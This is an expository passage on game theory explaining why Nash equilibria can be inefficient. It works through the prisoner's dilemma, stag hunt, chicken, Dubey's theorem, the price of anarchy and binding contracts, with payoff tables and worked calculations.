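# Inefficient Nash equilibria, and how contracts, mediators and repeated play improve on them

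## Games, equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. In many games, the players reach an equilibrium even though they would all prefer another possible outcome, because none of them can bring about the better outcome alone.

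The prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose between two options, is the standard example. *Seventy-five years later, the prisoner's dilemma narrative continues to impart new wisdom* (2026) ranks it among the most important models in the social sciences. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in early 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American institute that had recruited mathematicians to study military strategy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025), they seem to have regarded it as a counterexample to the view that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games, and they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row.

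The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story of the prisoners to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. In the usual telling, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers both the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor charge. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both are worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent. Rasmusen (2005), who had corresponded with Tucker about the story's origin, gives the title of Tucker's May 1950 handout as "A Two-Person Dilemma". The name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in 1957, in a book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. The second of six small examples in Nash's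 *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) has the same structure, but Nash drew no special attention to it.

### The standard payoff table

A game in strategic form consists of a list of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function, which assigns every player a number for each combination of strategies. The players choose once, each without knowing what the others have chosen. Nash also assumed that they act "without collaboration or communication".

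Prison sentences make awkward payoffs, because less is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia has a second story that is easier to put into numbers. Bill owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must either keep their cap or give it to the other. Suppose that each values the cap they own at 1 and the other's cap at 2. If both keep, each has 1. If both give, each has 2. If Bill gives and Rose keeps, Bill has nothing and Rose has two caps, worth 3. Write "cooperate" for giving and "defect" for keeping, let one player choose the row and the other the column, and the result is this table, with Row's payoff first in each cell:

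| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper to that year's economics prize, uses the same four pairs of numbers as its example. Game theorists call the payoff for defecting alone T (temptation), for mutual cooperation R (reward), for mutual defection P (punishment), and for cooperating alone S (the sucker's payoff). Here T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. A symmetric two-by-two game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

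### Dominance and equilibrium

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting in both cases, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy does better whatever the other players do. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for Column.

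This argument requires Row to know only Row's own payoffs. Row does not need to know what Column wants or whether Column is rational, or to guess what Column will do.

Lotteries do not help either. A pure strategy is a plain choice, here cooperate or defect. A mixed strategy is a private lottery over pure strategies, such as rolling a die in secret and cooperating on a six. Suppose Row cooperates with probability p and Column, independently, with probability q. Row's expected payoff is then

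2pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 3(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 2q.

In this table, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Row controls only p, the probability that Row cooperates, and so does best by setting p to zero.

A Nash equilibrium has to survive a check on every player separately. In symbols, a combination of strategies s is an equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy tᵢ, the payoff uᵢ(s) is at least as high as the payoff i would get by switching to tᵢ while everyone else stayed put. The check takes four steps here:

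- Both cooperate (2, 2): Row gains by switching, from 2 to 3. Not an equilibrium.
- Row cooperates, Column defects (0, 3): Row gains by switching, from 0 to 1. Not an equilibrium.
- Row defects, Column cooperates (3, 0): Column gains by switching, from 0 to 1. Not an equilibrium.
- Both defect (1, 1): either player would fall from 1 to 0 by switching. An equilibrium.

Since every mixed strategy that gives cooperation some weight does worse than plain defection, (1, 1) is the only equilibrium, even when players can randomize. Nash proved two general facts behind this result. First, a strictly dominated strategy is never part of an equilibrium, so one can eliminate such strategies before looking for equilibria. Second, every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, has no equilibrium in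 pure strategies, but it has one in which both players pick each move a third of the time. The existence theorem does not guarantee that an equilibrium is good for the players.

Weak dominance is a looser relation and less safe to reason from. One strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. If the lone cooperator's payoff in the table rises from 0 to 1, both choices yield 1 against a defector, while against a cooperator defection still yields 3 and cooperation 2, so defection dominates only weakly. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls it the only one in such a game, but this is a mistake. If Row cooperates and Column defects, Row gets 1 either way and Column would lose by switching, so that outcome is also an equilibrium, as is the one with the roles reversed. A remedy that makes the good choice only weakly dominant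 may therefore leave the bad equilibrium in place.

### Efficient outcomes and feasible payoffs

An outcome is inefficient, or Pareto inefficient after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if some feasible alternative is better for at least one player and worse for none. Mutual defection, the equilibrium, is inefficient because both players prefer (2, 2). The other three cells in the table are efficient, even the lopsided ones. At (3, 0), for example, Column can't get more without Row getting less. Efficiency is a weak standard and has nothing to do with fairness, but it can be applied without comparing one player's satisfaction with the other's.

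Players who can randomize or take turns can obtain averages of the four cells, so the feasible payoffs are all the weighted averages of (2, 2), (0, 3), (3, 0) and (1, 1). On a graph, they fill a four-sided figure with those pairs as its corners. For instance, (2.5, 1) is feasible because it lies halfway between (2, 2) and (3, 0), but (3, 3) is not feasible because it lies outside the figure.

To reach an average reliably, the players may have to randomize together. A correlated strategy is a probability distribution over combinations of all the players' actions. In the simplest case, both players see the same coin toss. Row cooperates and Column defects on heads, and they do the reverse on tails, so exactly one player defects every time. Two private coins cannot do this, because if each player cooperates independently with probability one half, both cooperate a quarter of the time and both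 defect a quarter of the time. In the usual method, described by Narahari (2012) in *Correlated Strategies and Correlated Equilibrium*, a reliable third party or a random number generator draws a whole combination, and each player then receives their own part of it.

On the standard table, the shared coin and the private coins both give each player an expected payoff of 1.5, because cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, whatever the other player does. The two methods give different results in Narahari's variant, where a lone defector gets 6 instead of 3. There the shared coin gives each player 3 on average, and two private fair coins give 2.25. If the players cooperate independently with the same probability, they do best at 2/3, which gives each about 2.33. All three averages are higher than the 2 each player gets from mutual cooperation.

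Narahari's variant satisfies T > R > P > S, so it is a prisoner's dilemma, but mutual cooperation is no longer efficient in it. Many authors therefore add the condition 2R > T + S, which rules out games where players would do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating steadily. The standard table meets this condition, since 2R is 4 and T + S is 3. *Evolutionary games on graphs* lists it as a usual extra assumption when the game is repeated, because turn-taking then becomes practical. The ordering T > R > P > S uses only the ranking of payoffs, but the added condition compares R with the average of T and S, which makes sense only if the sizes of the gaps between payoffs are meaningful. Game theorists therefore scale payoffs so that a player always prefers the lottery with the higher expected payoff.

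A player would reject some feasible payoffs. A player's security level is the lowest payoff that the others can impose on a player who responds as well as possible. Suppose Column cooperates with probability q. Row's best response is always to defect, which pays 1 + 2q. This is lowest when Column never cooperates, so Row's security level is 1, and so is Column's. An arrangement in which Row always cooperates and Column always defects is feasible, but Row has no reason to accept it, because it pays Row 0 and Row can guarantee at least 1 by defecting.

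The remaining part of the four-sided figure, where both players get at least 1, has corners (1, 1), (2.5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2.5). The equilibrium is the worst of these corners, (1, 1), so any gain from changing the game means moving to another point in this region.

### What the payoffs stand for

Payoffs in game theory stand for everything a player cares about, including fairness, loyalty, guilt and the welfare of the other player, so the numbers in the table already account for any kindness between the players. Two charities, each devoted entirely to its own beneficiaries, could face exactly this table. "Selfish" play then means only that each pursues its own aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same general point that a group whose members rationally pursue any goals at all may achieve less than if they had not pursued those goals individually.

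Suppose instead that the table lists dollars, and that each player values a dollar for the other at some fraction *a* of a dollar for themselves. Cooperating costs a player one dollar and gives the other two, so it is worthwhile whenever *a* is more than 1/2. Two players who care this much about each other's money will both cooperate. They are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because cooperation is the dominant strategy once the payoffs include their concern for each other.

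Ken Binmore treats payoffs as revealed preferences. On his view, the payoff for defecting is higher because the player would choose to defect, so cooperating in a true prisoner's dilemma is impossible by definition. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, agrees that players will defect but rejects Binmore's argument for it. Lehtinen argues that choices made in a game cannot define its payoffs, since the players never get to choose among all four outcomes. Each picks a row or a column, and an observer sees only the resulting cell. On Lehtinen's account, payoffs represent preferences the players already have, and players defect because a strictly dominant strategy is the better choice given those preferences.

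Lehtinen's reading is more useful because it separates the description of the game from the prediction of how people will play it, so the prediction is not true by definition. It still leaves a difficulty for experiments, because researchers can set the money but not the payoffs. A subject who cooperates in the laboratory may have misunderstood the payoff table, or may care about the other subject and so be playing a different game from the one described in the instructions.

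If the table shows the players' true payoffs, those payoffs already account for any good intentions, and defection still dominates. The players can, however, try to change the game. Nash took a step in this direction when he proposed modeling negotiation as a series of moves in a larger game that contains the original. The players might sign a binding contract about what each will do, bring in a mediator to advise them or act for them, or play the game repeatedly, so that defecting now can reduce the defector's later payoffs.

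## Why equilibrium play can leave everyone worse off

Two players who each make their best choice in the standard table get 1 each when they could have had 2. This result assumes that each player's action affects the other's payoff, each player weighs only their own payoff, the players choose independently, and no promise binds them. If any of these assumptions fails, the argument no longer shows that they must end up at an inefficient outcome.

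### The four premises

Economists call the effect of one person's action on someone else's payoff an externality. In the formula for Row's expected payoff in the standard table, 1 − p + 2q, the term −p is Row's loss from cooperating, and 2q is Row's gain from Column's cooperation, which Row cannot influence. If neither player benefited from the other's cooperation, Row would get 1 − p and Column would get 1 − q. Both would still defect, because cooperating would still lower their own payoffs, but neither could do better. The inefficiency in the original game therefore comes entirely from the benefits that the players fail to give each other.

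*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) makes the same separation for games in general. Its "nonstrategic" component is the part of each player's payoff that depends only on what the others do. This component doesn't affect which outcomes are equilibria, but it does affect which are efficient. Two games can therefore give every player the same incentives to change strategy, and so have the same equilibria, even though those equilibria are efficient in one game and far from efficient in the other.

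An externality causes inefficiency when players would choose differently if they bore all the effects of their actions. Someone who plants a front garden for their own pleasure also pleases the neighbors, but this causes no inefficiency because they would have planted it anyway.

The assumption that players care only about their own payoffs matters because they rank the outcomes differently. Row likes (3, 0) best and Column likes it least. If Row's payoff equaled Column's in every cell, neither would want to leave the best cell, although they might still fail to reach it.

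Promises do not help if there is no penalty for breaking them. Suppose both players promise to cooperate and then go to separate rooms. Row still gains 1 by breaking the promise, whether or not Column keeps it. The promise changes Row's choice only if Row would also lose more than 1 by breaking it, through guilt, a fine or a damaged reputation.

Making the players' moves depend on a shared signal, such as a coin that both can see, is not enough to get them to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. A player whose signal is "cooperate" still gains by defecting. *Efficiency of Classical and Quantum Games Equilibria* notes that the game's only correlated equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of recommendations that both players would want to follow, is mutual defection. Letting Column see Row's move before choosing would not help either, because Column does better by defecting after either move.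 Row would have a reason to cooperate only if doing so made Column more likely to cooperate.

### Should two identical reasoners cooperate?

Some think this link exists whenever the players are alike. Anatol Rapoport argued in 1966 that rational players in a symmetric game will choose the same action, and will therefore cooperate, because both prefer (2, 2) to (1, 1). Douglas Hofstadter independently made the same argument in 1983 for a prisoner's dilemma with many players. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (Sasidevan and Sinha, 2015) recounts this history and turns the idea into a solution concept, the co-action equilibrium.

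In a co-action equilibrium, each player assumes that the other will arrive at the same strategy, which may be a mixed one. Then q equals p, and Row's payoff of 1 − p + 2q becomes 1 + p. This is highest at p = 1, so both players cooperate. The same is true in any prisoner's dilemma where 2R is at least T + S. If T is larger, the players randomize. In Narahari's variant, where a lone defector gets 6, each player cooperates with probability 2/3. As T grows without limit, this probability falls toward one half.

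According to Sasidevan and Sinha, Ken Binmore objects that such arguments confine the players to the main diagonal of the table, where both do the same thing, and so replace two individual decisions with one collective decision. Sasidevan and Sinha reply that their own players randomize and can land in any of the four cells. This does not answer the objection, because both players must still use the same probability, and Row cannot change Column's probability by changing Row's own. Defecting therefore still gives Row a higher payoff, however similar their reasoning was.

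Sasidevan and Sinha also find an inconsistency in Nash's approach, because the players know that they are equally rational, yet each considers deviating alone. But considering a deviation is only a way to test a proposed answer. If cooperation were the uniquely rational choice, both players would know this, and each would see that defecting against a cooperator gives a higher payoff. Cooperation therefore fails the test, while defection passes it. Symmetry implies at most that equally rational players make the same choice, which they also do when both defect.

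The remaining disagreement is about whether Row should treat its own choice as evidence of Column's. Suppose Row believes that Column will match Row's action with probability m, whichever action Row takes. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2m, and defecting has 3(1 − m) + m, or 3 − 2m. By this calculation, Row should cooperate if m is above 3/4. The opposing view is that Row should count only what its choice causes. Row's choice does not affect Column's, and defecting adds 1 to Row's payoff whatever Column does. Nash equilibrium follows this causal calculation. If one mechanism set both moves, a single chooser would be picking between (2, 2) and (1, 1), and the game would not be a prisoner's dilemma.

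Laboratory results do not establish whether co-action explains cooperation. Subjects in prisoner's dilemma experiments cooperate about half the time on average, with wide variation between experiments, and they cooperate less as the temptation rises relative to the reward. Sasidevan and Sinha consider this decline consistent with co-action, but ordinary concern for others predicts it too. A subject who values the other player's dollar at a fraction *a* of their own, and expects the other to cooperate, will cooperate if R + aR is more than T + aS, which becomes harder to satisfy as T rises. Sasidevan and Sinha also note that talking before play increases cooperation, perhaps because players affirm shared values, but talk could equally make subjects reluctant to break their word.

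### Stag hunt and chicken

Players can also do badly in games that have a good equilibrium. Swapping one pair of payoffs in the standard table produces two well-known examples.

If T and R change places, mutual cooperation pays 3 and defecting alone pays 2. The order is now R > T > P > S, and the game is a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch hares alone:

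| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both hunt stag, neither wants to switch, and no other outcome is as good for either of them. But hunting hare together is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switched alone would see their payoff fall from 1 to 0. Row does better hunting stag only if Column is more than 50% likely to do the same. Two hunters who both prefer the stag, and know that the other does too, may still hunt hare because each doubts that the other will hunt stag.

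In games with common interests, a single outcome is best for everyone. Aumann and Sorin remark that, even in these games, the conditions that necessarily lead to cooperation are narrow. Still, Sasidevan and Sinha report that most subjects who play a stag hunt once coordinate on the better outcome, although one of the works they cite for this has "coordination failure" in its title.

If P and S change places in the standard table instead, the worst outcome is for both players to defect. The order is T > R > S > P, and the game is chicken. Two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or drive on:

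| | Column swerves | Column drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Row drives on** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Neither action dominates here, since each driver wants to do the opposite of the other. In each of the two pure equilibria, one driver swerves and the other drives on. Both equilibria are efficient, but each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves, and if both drive on hoping for it, they crash. In the mixed equilibrium, each drives on with probability one half, so they crash a quarter of the time and get 1.5 each on average, less than the 2 each would get if both swerved. A mediator who privately recommends an action to each driver can prevent these crashes, although such advice does not help in the prisoner's dilemma.

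The remedy therefore depends on the game. Hunters need only be confident that the others will cooperate, and drivers need a way to settle who gives way. In the prisoner's dilemma, confidence that the other player will cooperate does not weaken the incentive to defect.

A single task can pass from one type of game to another as its cost changes. In *Optimal strategies and cost-benefit analysis of the n-player weightlifting game*, the members of a group decide whether to help lift a weight. A successful lift is worth b to each of them, and helping costs c. In one numerical case with four people, the first helper raises the chance of success by 0.013, the second by 0.019, the third by 0.026 and the fourth by 0.034. What happens depends on the ratio c/b:

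- Below 0.013, it pays to help even alone, so everyone helps.
- Between 0.013 and 0.034, nobody would start alone, but a fourth person would join three others. Everyone helping and nobody helping are both equilibria, as in the stag hunt.
- Between 0.034 and 0.092, even the fourth person would rather stay out, so nobody helps. Yet four helpers together raise the chance of success by 0.092, which is worth more to each than the cost. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
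- Above 0.092, the lift is not worth the effort, and it is efficient for nobody to help.

### Dubey's theorem

In the working paper *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria* (1983; journal version 1986), Dubey proved that Nash equilibria are normally inefficient when players can adjust their strategies smoothly and their equilibrium choices are not at the extremes.

In the theorem, each player picks a point from a simplex, a shape such as a line segment or a triangle. The probabilities with which a player mixes a list of actions form a simplex, for example. A vertex is a corner of the simplex: an endpoint of the segment or, for a player who mixes actions, a pure strategy. Each payoff function is twice continuously differentiable, so it has no jumps or kinks. There is then an open and dense set of payoff functions for which all of the following hold:

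- The game has finitely many equilibria.
- If an equilibrium is efficient, at least one player is at a vertex of their strategy set.
- If an equilibrium is strong, at most one player is not at a vertex. In a strong equilibrium, no group of players can change their strategies together in a way that helps one of them and harms none of them.

"Open and dense" is a precise form of "nearly all". Some arbitrarily small change in payoffs brings any game into the set, and a game inside the set stays there if its payoffs change slightly. Mathematicians say that a property shared by all games in such a set holds for generic payoffs.

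The claim about efficiency is easiest to understand with two players who each choose one number, x for the first and y for the second. Suppose that in equilibrium neither number is at the end of its range. Each player has made the best choice given the other's, so the derivative of their payoff with respect to their own number is zero: ∂u₁/∂x = 0 and ∂u₂/∂y = 0. But the derivatives with respect to the other player's number, ∂u₁/∂y and ∂u₂/∂x, need not be zero. If neither is, suppose both players change their numbers by a small amount ε in the direction that helps the other. Each loses an amount proportional to ε² from their own change and gains an amount proportional to ε from the other's, so both are better off when ε is small enough. The equilibrium can therefore be efficient only if ∂u₁/∂y or ∂u₂/∂x is also zero, and a slight change in payoffs would make it nonzero.

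The argument fails at a vertex, where a player is at the end of a range. Their payoff may fall steeply as they move inward, so the loss from a small concession can be as large as the gain.

Dubey illustrates the theorem with an example that he credits to Rogawski. Two people share an office. One sets the temperature x and the other the brightness y, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Each has an ideal combination, and their loss is the squared distance from it. Suppose the first person's ideal is (0.2, 0.8) and the second's is (0.8, 0.2). The first person sets x to 0.2 whatever the brightness is, and the second sets y to 0.2 whatever the temperature is, so the only equilibrium is (0.2, 0.2). Each person gets their ideal setting on their own dial but is 0.6 away on the other, for a loss of 0.36. At (0.5, 0.5), each is 0.3 away on both dials, and the loss is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, half as much.

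Small steps help both people here too. If both turn their dials up by ε, each person's own move raises their cost by ε², and the other's move lowers it by 1.2ε − ε². Each person's total cost is then 0.36 − 1.2ε + 2ε², which is lowest at ε = 0.3, where the dials are at (0.5, 0.5). When both people's ideals lie strictly between the ends of the scale, the equilibrium is efficient only if they agree exactly on the temperature or on the brightness. But if both would like it hotter and brighter than the dials allow, the equilibrium is (1, 1), which is efficient and stays so if their tastes shift a little.

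In the standard prisoner's dilemma, defection dominates, so both players defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. The theorem does not prove that this equilibrium is inefficient, because both players are at a vertex when they defect, and equilibria of that kind can be efficient or inefficient. For example, if cooperating gave the other player only 0.5 instead of 2, defection would still dominate, but two cooperators would get 0.5 each and two defectors 1 each, and mutual defection would be efficient.

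For ordinary payoff tables with mixed strategies, Dubey's result implies that a generic game has no efficient equilibrium in which every player randomizes. The mixed equilibria of the stag hunt and chicken tables fit this pattern, since both give each player 1.5 when another outcome would give each at least 2. In a generic table, a strong equilibrium uses only pure strategies. *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* (2015) shows that the set of games with a strong equilibrium in which anyone randomizes has measure zero, so payoffs drawn independently from continuous distributions would produce such a game with probability zero.

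### Equilibria in random games

Dubey's theorem leaves open how often pure equilibria are inefficient. Joel Cohen studied this in 1998 by filling payoff tables with independent random draws from a continuous distribution. *How Often Should One Cooperate?* (Taylor, 2010) restates the formula for the probability that a pure equilibrium is efficient relative to the other cells of the table.

In a two-by-two table, a pure equilibrium is efficient with probability 8/9. Only the diagonally opposite cell can be better for both players, because a move along a row or column makes the player who switches worse off. Row's equilibrium payoff is the larger of two draws, and Row's payoff in the opposite cell is a third draw, which is the largest with probability 1/3. The same is true for Column, so the opposite cell is better for both with probability 1/9. The inefficient equilibria include those of prisoner's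 dilemmas and the hare equilibria of stag hunts. With three strategies each, the formula gives about one inefficient equilibrium in five, and with very many strategies about two in five.

By contrast, when all players have the same number of strategies and the number of players grows without limit, the probability that a pure equilibrium is efficient approaches 1. With n players and two strategies each, each cell that could improve on the equilibrium for everyone does so with probability (1/3)ⁿ. There are fewer than 2ⁿ such cells, so the chance that at least one does is below (2/3)ⁿ, which is less than 2% for ten players.

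Large groups can still fall short of the best average payoff. Quattropani and Scarsini (2020), in *Efficiency of Equilibria in Games with Random Payoffs*, found that as the number of players grows, the average payoff per player at every pure equilibrium, if there is one, approaches the expected value of the larger of two payoff draws. For payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, that is about 0.67, whereas their formula for the best cell in the payoff table gives about 0.82. Equilibria in large random games are nearly always efficient because almost any change hurts someone, even when it would raise the average considerably.

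The degree of conflict also matters, but surprisingly, equilibria are more likely to be inefficient when the players' interests coincide than when they are opposed. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium is efficient because no change can benefit both players. When two players with m strategies each have identical payoffs in every cell, Taylor gives the probability that a pure equilibrium is efficient as (2m − 1)/m², which is 75% for two strategies and 19% for ten. A pure equilibrium is the best of the 2m − 1 cells in its own row and column, but to be efficient it must be the best of all m² cells. The best cell is always an equilibrium, but shared interests also create many poor equilibria where the players can get stuck.

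Cohen's simulations of two-player games, which included mixed equilibria, gave similar results. As the number of strategies rose, the total payoff at the best equilibrium got closer, in relative terms, to the highest possible total, while the total at the worst equilibrium was much further below it.

These frequencies come from tables of random numbers, but real interactions are not a random sample of possible games. *A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win–win outcomes* makes this point and models one reason for it, which is that people can change the institutions they live under. When self-interested agents in the model changed their games step by step, the share of games with win–win outcomes rose from 25% to 50%.

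### The price of anarchy

Inefficient equilibria can differ greatly in how much the players lose, and computer scientists measure the loss with two ratios. The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. When players have payoffs instead of costs, it is the highest possible total payoff divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. Quattropani and Scarsini credit the price of anarchy to Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou in 1999 and the price of stability to Schulz and Stier-Moses in 2003.

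The two ratios distinguish the three games already described:

| Game | Highest total | Total at best equilibrium | Total at worst equilibrium | Price of stability | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Chicken | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4/3 |

When the price of stability is above 1, no equilibrium reaches the highest total payoff, so players cannot reach it by coordinating on a better equilibrium.

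The best-known calculation uses an example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Many drivers travel between the same two towns, and each is a negligible part of the traffic. One road always takes an hour. The other takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. The second road is faster unless everyone is on it, so in equilibrium all the drivers take it, and every trip lasts an hour.

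Suppose that a planner puts a fraction x of the drivers on the second road. The average time is x·x + (1 − x)·1 = 1 − x + x², which is lowest at x = 1/2. Half the drivers then take half an hour and the other half take an hour, for an average of 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. Compared with the equilibrium, half the drivers save half an hour and nobody takes longer, so the equilibrium is also Pareto inefficient. The cause is again an externality, because each driver on the second road slows the others there but ignores this effect when choosing a road.

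When each driver has a negligible effect on traffic and travel times are straight-line functions of traffic with no negative coefficients, the worst possible ratio of equilibrium cost to lowest possible cost is 4/3 in any road network. When each player is large enough to affect the delay, the limit is 5/2, and Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, gives a short proof. Let C be the total cost at an equilibrium and C* the lowest possible total. No player gains by switching alone to their part of the lowest-cost outcome, so C is at most the sum of the costs each player would face after switching alone. In these games, that sum is at most (5/3)C* + (1/3)C. Rearranging gives C ≤ (5/2)C*.

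Other games have much higher ratios. If the second road in Pigou's example takes x¹⁰ hours, the ratio is about 3.5. *Cities at Play* (2026) gives an example with two neighborhoods, red and blue. When residents divide evenly, those in red get 1 but could get almost 1 + 2δ in blue, where δ is a small positive number. As people leave red, payoffs fall in both neighborhoods, but blue is always the better choice. The price of anarchy is (1 + δ)/(2δ), which is 50.5 when δ is 0.01 and grows without limit as δ approaches 0.

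Because the price of anarchy is a ratio of totals, it doesn't reflect how payoffs are divided. In chicken, (3, 1) and (2, 2) count as equally good. The ratio also depends on where the payoff scale has its zero. Adding 10 to every payoff in the standard table lowers the ratio from 2 to 24/22, or about 1.09, while subtracting 0.9 from every payoff raises it to 11. Neither change affects anyone's incentives. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) proved in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* that the 5/2 limit depends on a similar convention. If the cost formulas may contain negative coefficients, even games with two players and two strategies each can have arbitrarily high ratios, although every actual cost remains positive. The ratio is therefore more informative for quantities with a natural zero, such as travel time, than for payoffs in general.

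A low ratio also means little if the players never reach an equilibrium, as Roughgarden points out. His proof partly addresses this, because it also covers the average cost over time for players who learn well enough that no single fixed strategy would have done noticeably better in hindsight. Piliouras and colleagues show that the problem is still serious, because the worst pure equilibria in the games where the ratio reaches its usual limits are unstable. Players who adjust gradually would almost never end up there, so the ratio exaggerates the likely loss.

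The price of anarchy can also understate the loss. Suppose each of two identical roads takes xᵖ hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. The only equilibrium is an even split, which is also the best outcome, so the price of anarchy is 1. But if drivers react so strongly to yesterday's delays that they all switch roads together every day, each trip takes an hour instead of (1/2)ᵖ hours. That is 2ᵖ times as long, or 16 times when p is 4. Piliouras and colleagues proved that standard learning rules can lead to average losses of this size when drivers respond too sharply to delays.

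## Binding contracts to play a chosen way

Two players in a prisoner's dilemma would promise each other to cooperate if each could rely on the other's promise. They can rely on these promises if a court or other outside authority enforces a contract between them. In a 1991 textbook, the economist Roger Myerson modeled such contracts by treating "sign" as one more strategy. One can then look for Nash equilibria of the enlarged game in the usual way.

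### The contract-signing game

Narahari works through an example on the variant table, where a lone defector gets 6 instead of 3. The contract has two clauses. If both players sign, both must cooperate. If only one signs, the signer must defect. The clause about a lone signer is there because someone who had promised to cooperate unconditionally would get 0 against a defector. With signing added, the table becomes:

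| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| **Row defects** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Row signs** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If only one player signs the contract, that player defects, so signing differs from defecting only when both sign. Signing pays Row 6 if Column cooperates without a contract, 1 if Column defects and 2 if Column also signs. Defecting pays 6, 1 and 1 in the same cases, so signing weakly dominates it. Signing strictly dominates cooperating without a contract, which pays 2, 0 and 0.

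If both players sign, each gets 2 and would get only 1 by defecting instead, so both signing is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to defect without signing gets 1 whether or not they sign. But it is fragile, because if Row sees any chance that Column will sign, signing is strictly better for Row. A stag hunter, by comparison, needs to be more than 50% confident that the other hunter will hunt stag.

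Even a small fee for signing makes the bad equilibrium more stable, because a player who is sure that the other will not sign now has a reason not to sign either. With a fee of 0.1, Row signs only if Column is more than 10% likely to sign.

The same contract works on the standard payoff table, because the lone defector's payoff, whether 3 or 6, appears only in cases where signing and defecting give the same payoff.

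### A choice of two contracts

In the variant game, if the players toss a shared coin to choose who defects, each gets 3 on average, more than if both always cooperate. Under a coin-toss contract, both players must follow the toss if both sign, and a lone signer again defects.

Suppose the players can sign either this contract or the original one, which one can call the cooperation contract. If they sign different ones, each is the lone signer of their own, and both defect:

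| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column signs cooperation | Column signs coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| **Row defects** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Row signs cooperation** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Row signs coin toss** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Narahari lists four equilibria. In the first, both players defect and get 1. In the second, both sign the cooperation contract and get 2. In the third, both sign the coin-toss contract and get 3. In the fourth, both randomize, signing the cooperation contract with probability 2/3 and the coin-toss contract with probability 1/3. Against a player who randomizes like this, the cooperation contract yields an average of 2 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 5/3, and the coin-toss contract yields 1 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/3 = 5/3. Neither player can gain by switching, but they sign different contracts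 with probability 4/9, in which case both defect.

So adding a better contract can make the players worse off if an inferior one is also on offer. If only one contract were available, signing it would be weakly dominant. With both available, neither choice dominates the other, so the players have to coordinate on which to sign. A short conversation would probably settle it here, since both prefer the coin toss. Coordinating would be harder if the two contracts favored different players.

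The coin-toss contract also needs firmer enforcement than its average payoff suggests. It looks good to both players before the toss, but afterward the loser must cooperate and get 0 when defecting would yield 1. The enforcer has to hold the loser to the contract despite that temptation.

### Which payoffs a contract can reach

In general, a contract is a list of correlated strategies, one for every possible group of signers. With three players, it specifies what all three do if they all sign, what each pair does if the third player refuses, and what each player does as the only signer.

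The central result is that a given set of payoffs can be achieved in an equilibrium where everyone signs a contract if and only if those payoffs are feasible and give each player at least their security level.

Suppose first that the payoffs meet both conditions. Because they are feasible, some correlated strategy α produces them. Write vᵢ for player i's security level, and give the contract these clauses:

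- If everyone signs, they play α.
- If everyone except player i signs, the others jointly play the correlated strategy that holds i to vᵢ.
- If two or more players refuse, the signers may do anything.

If all the other players sign and player i refuses, i gets at most vᵢ, whatever i plays. If i signs too, i gets at least vᵢ. Nobody gains by refusing alone, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to sign.

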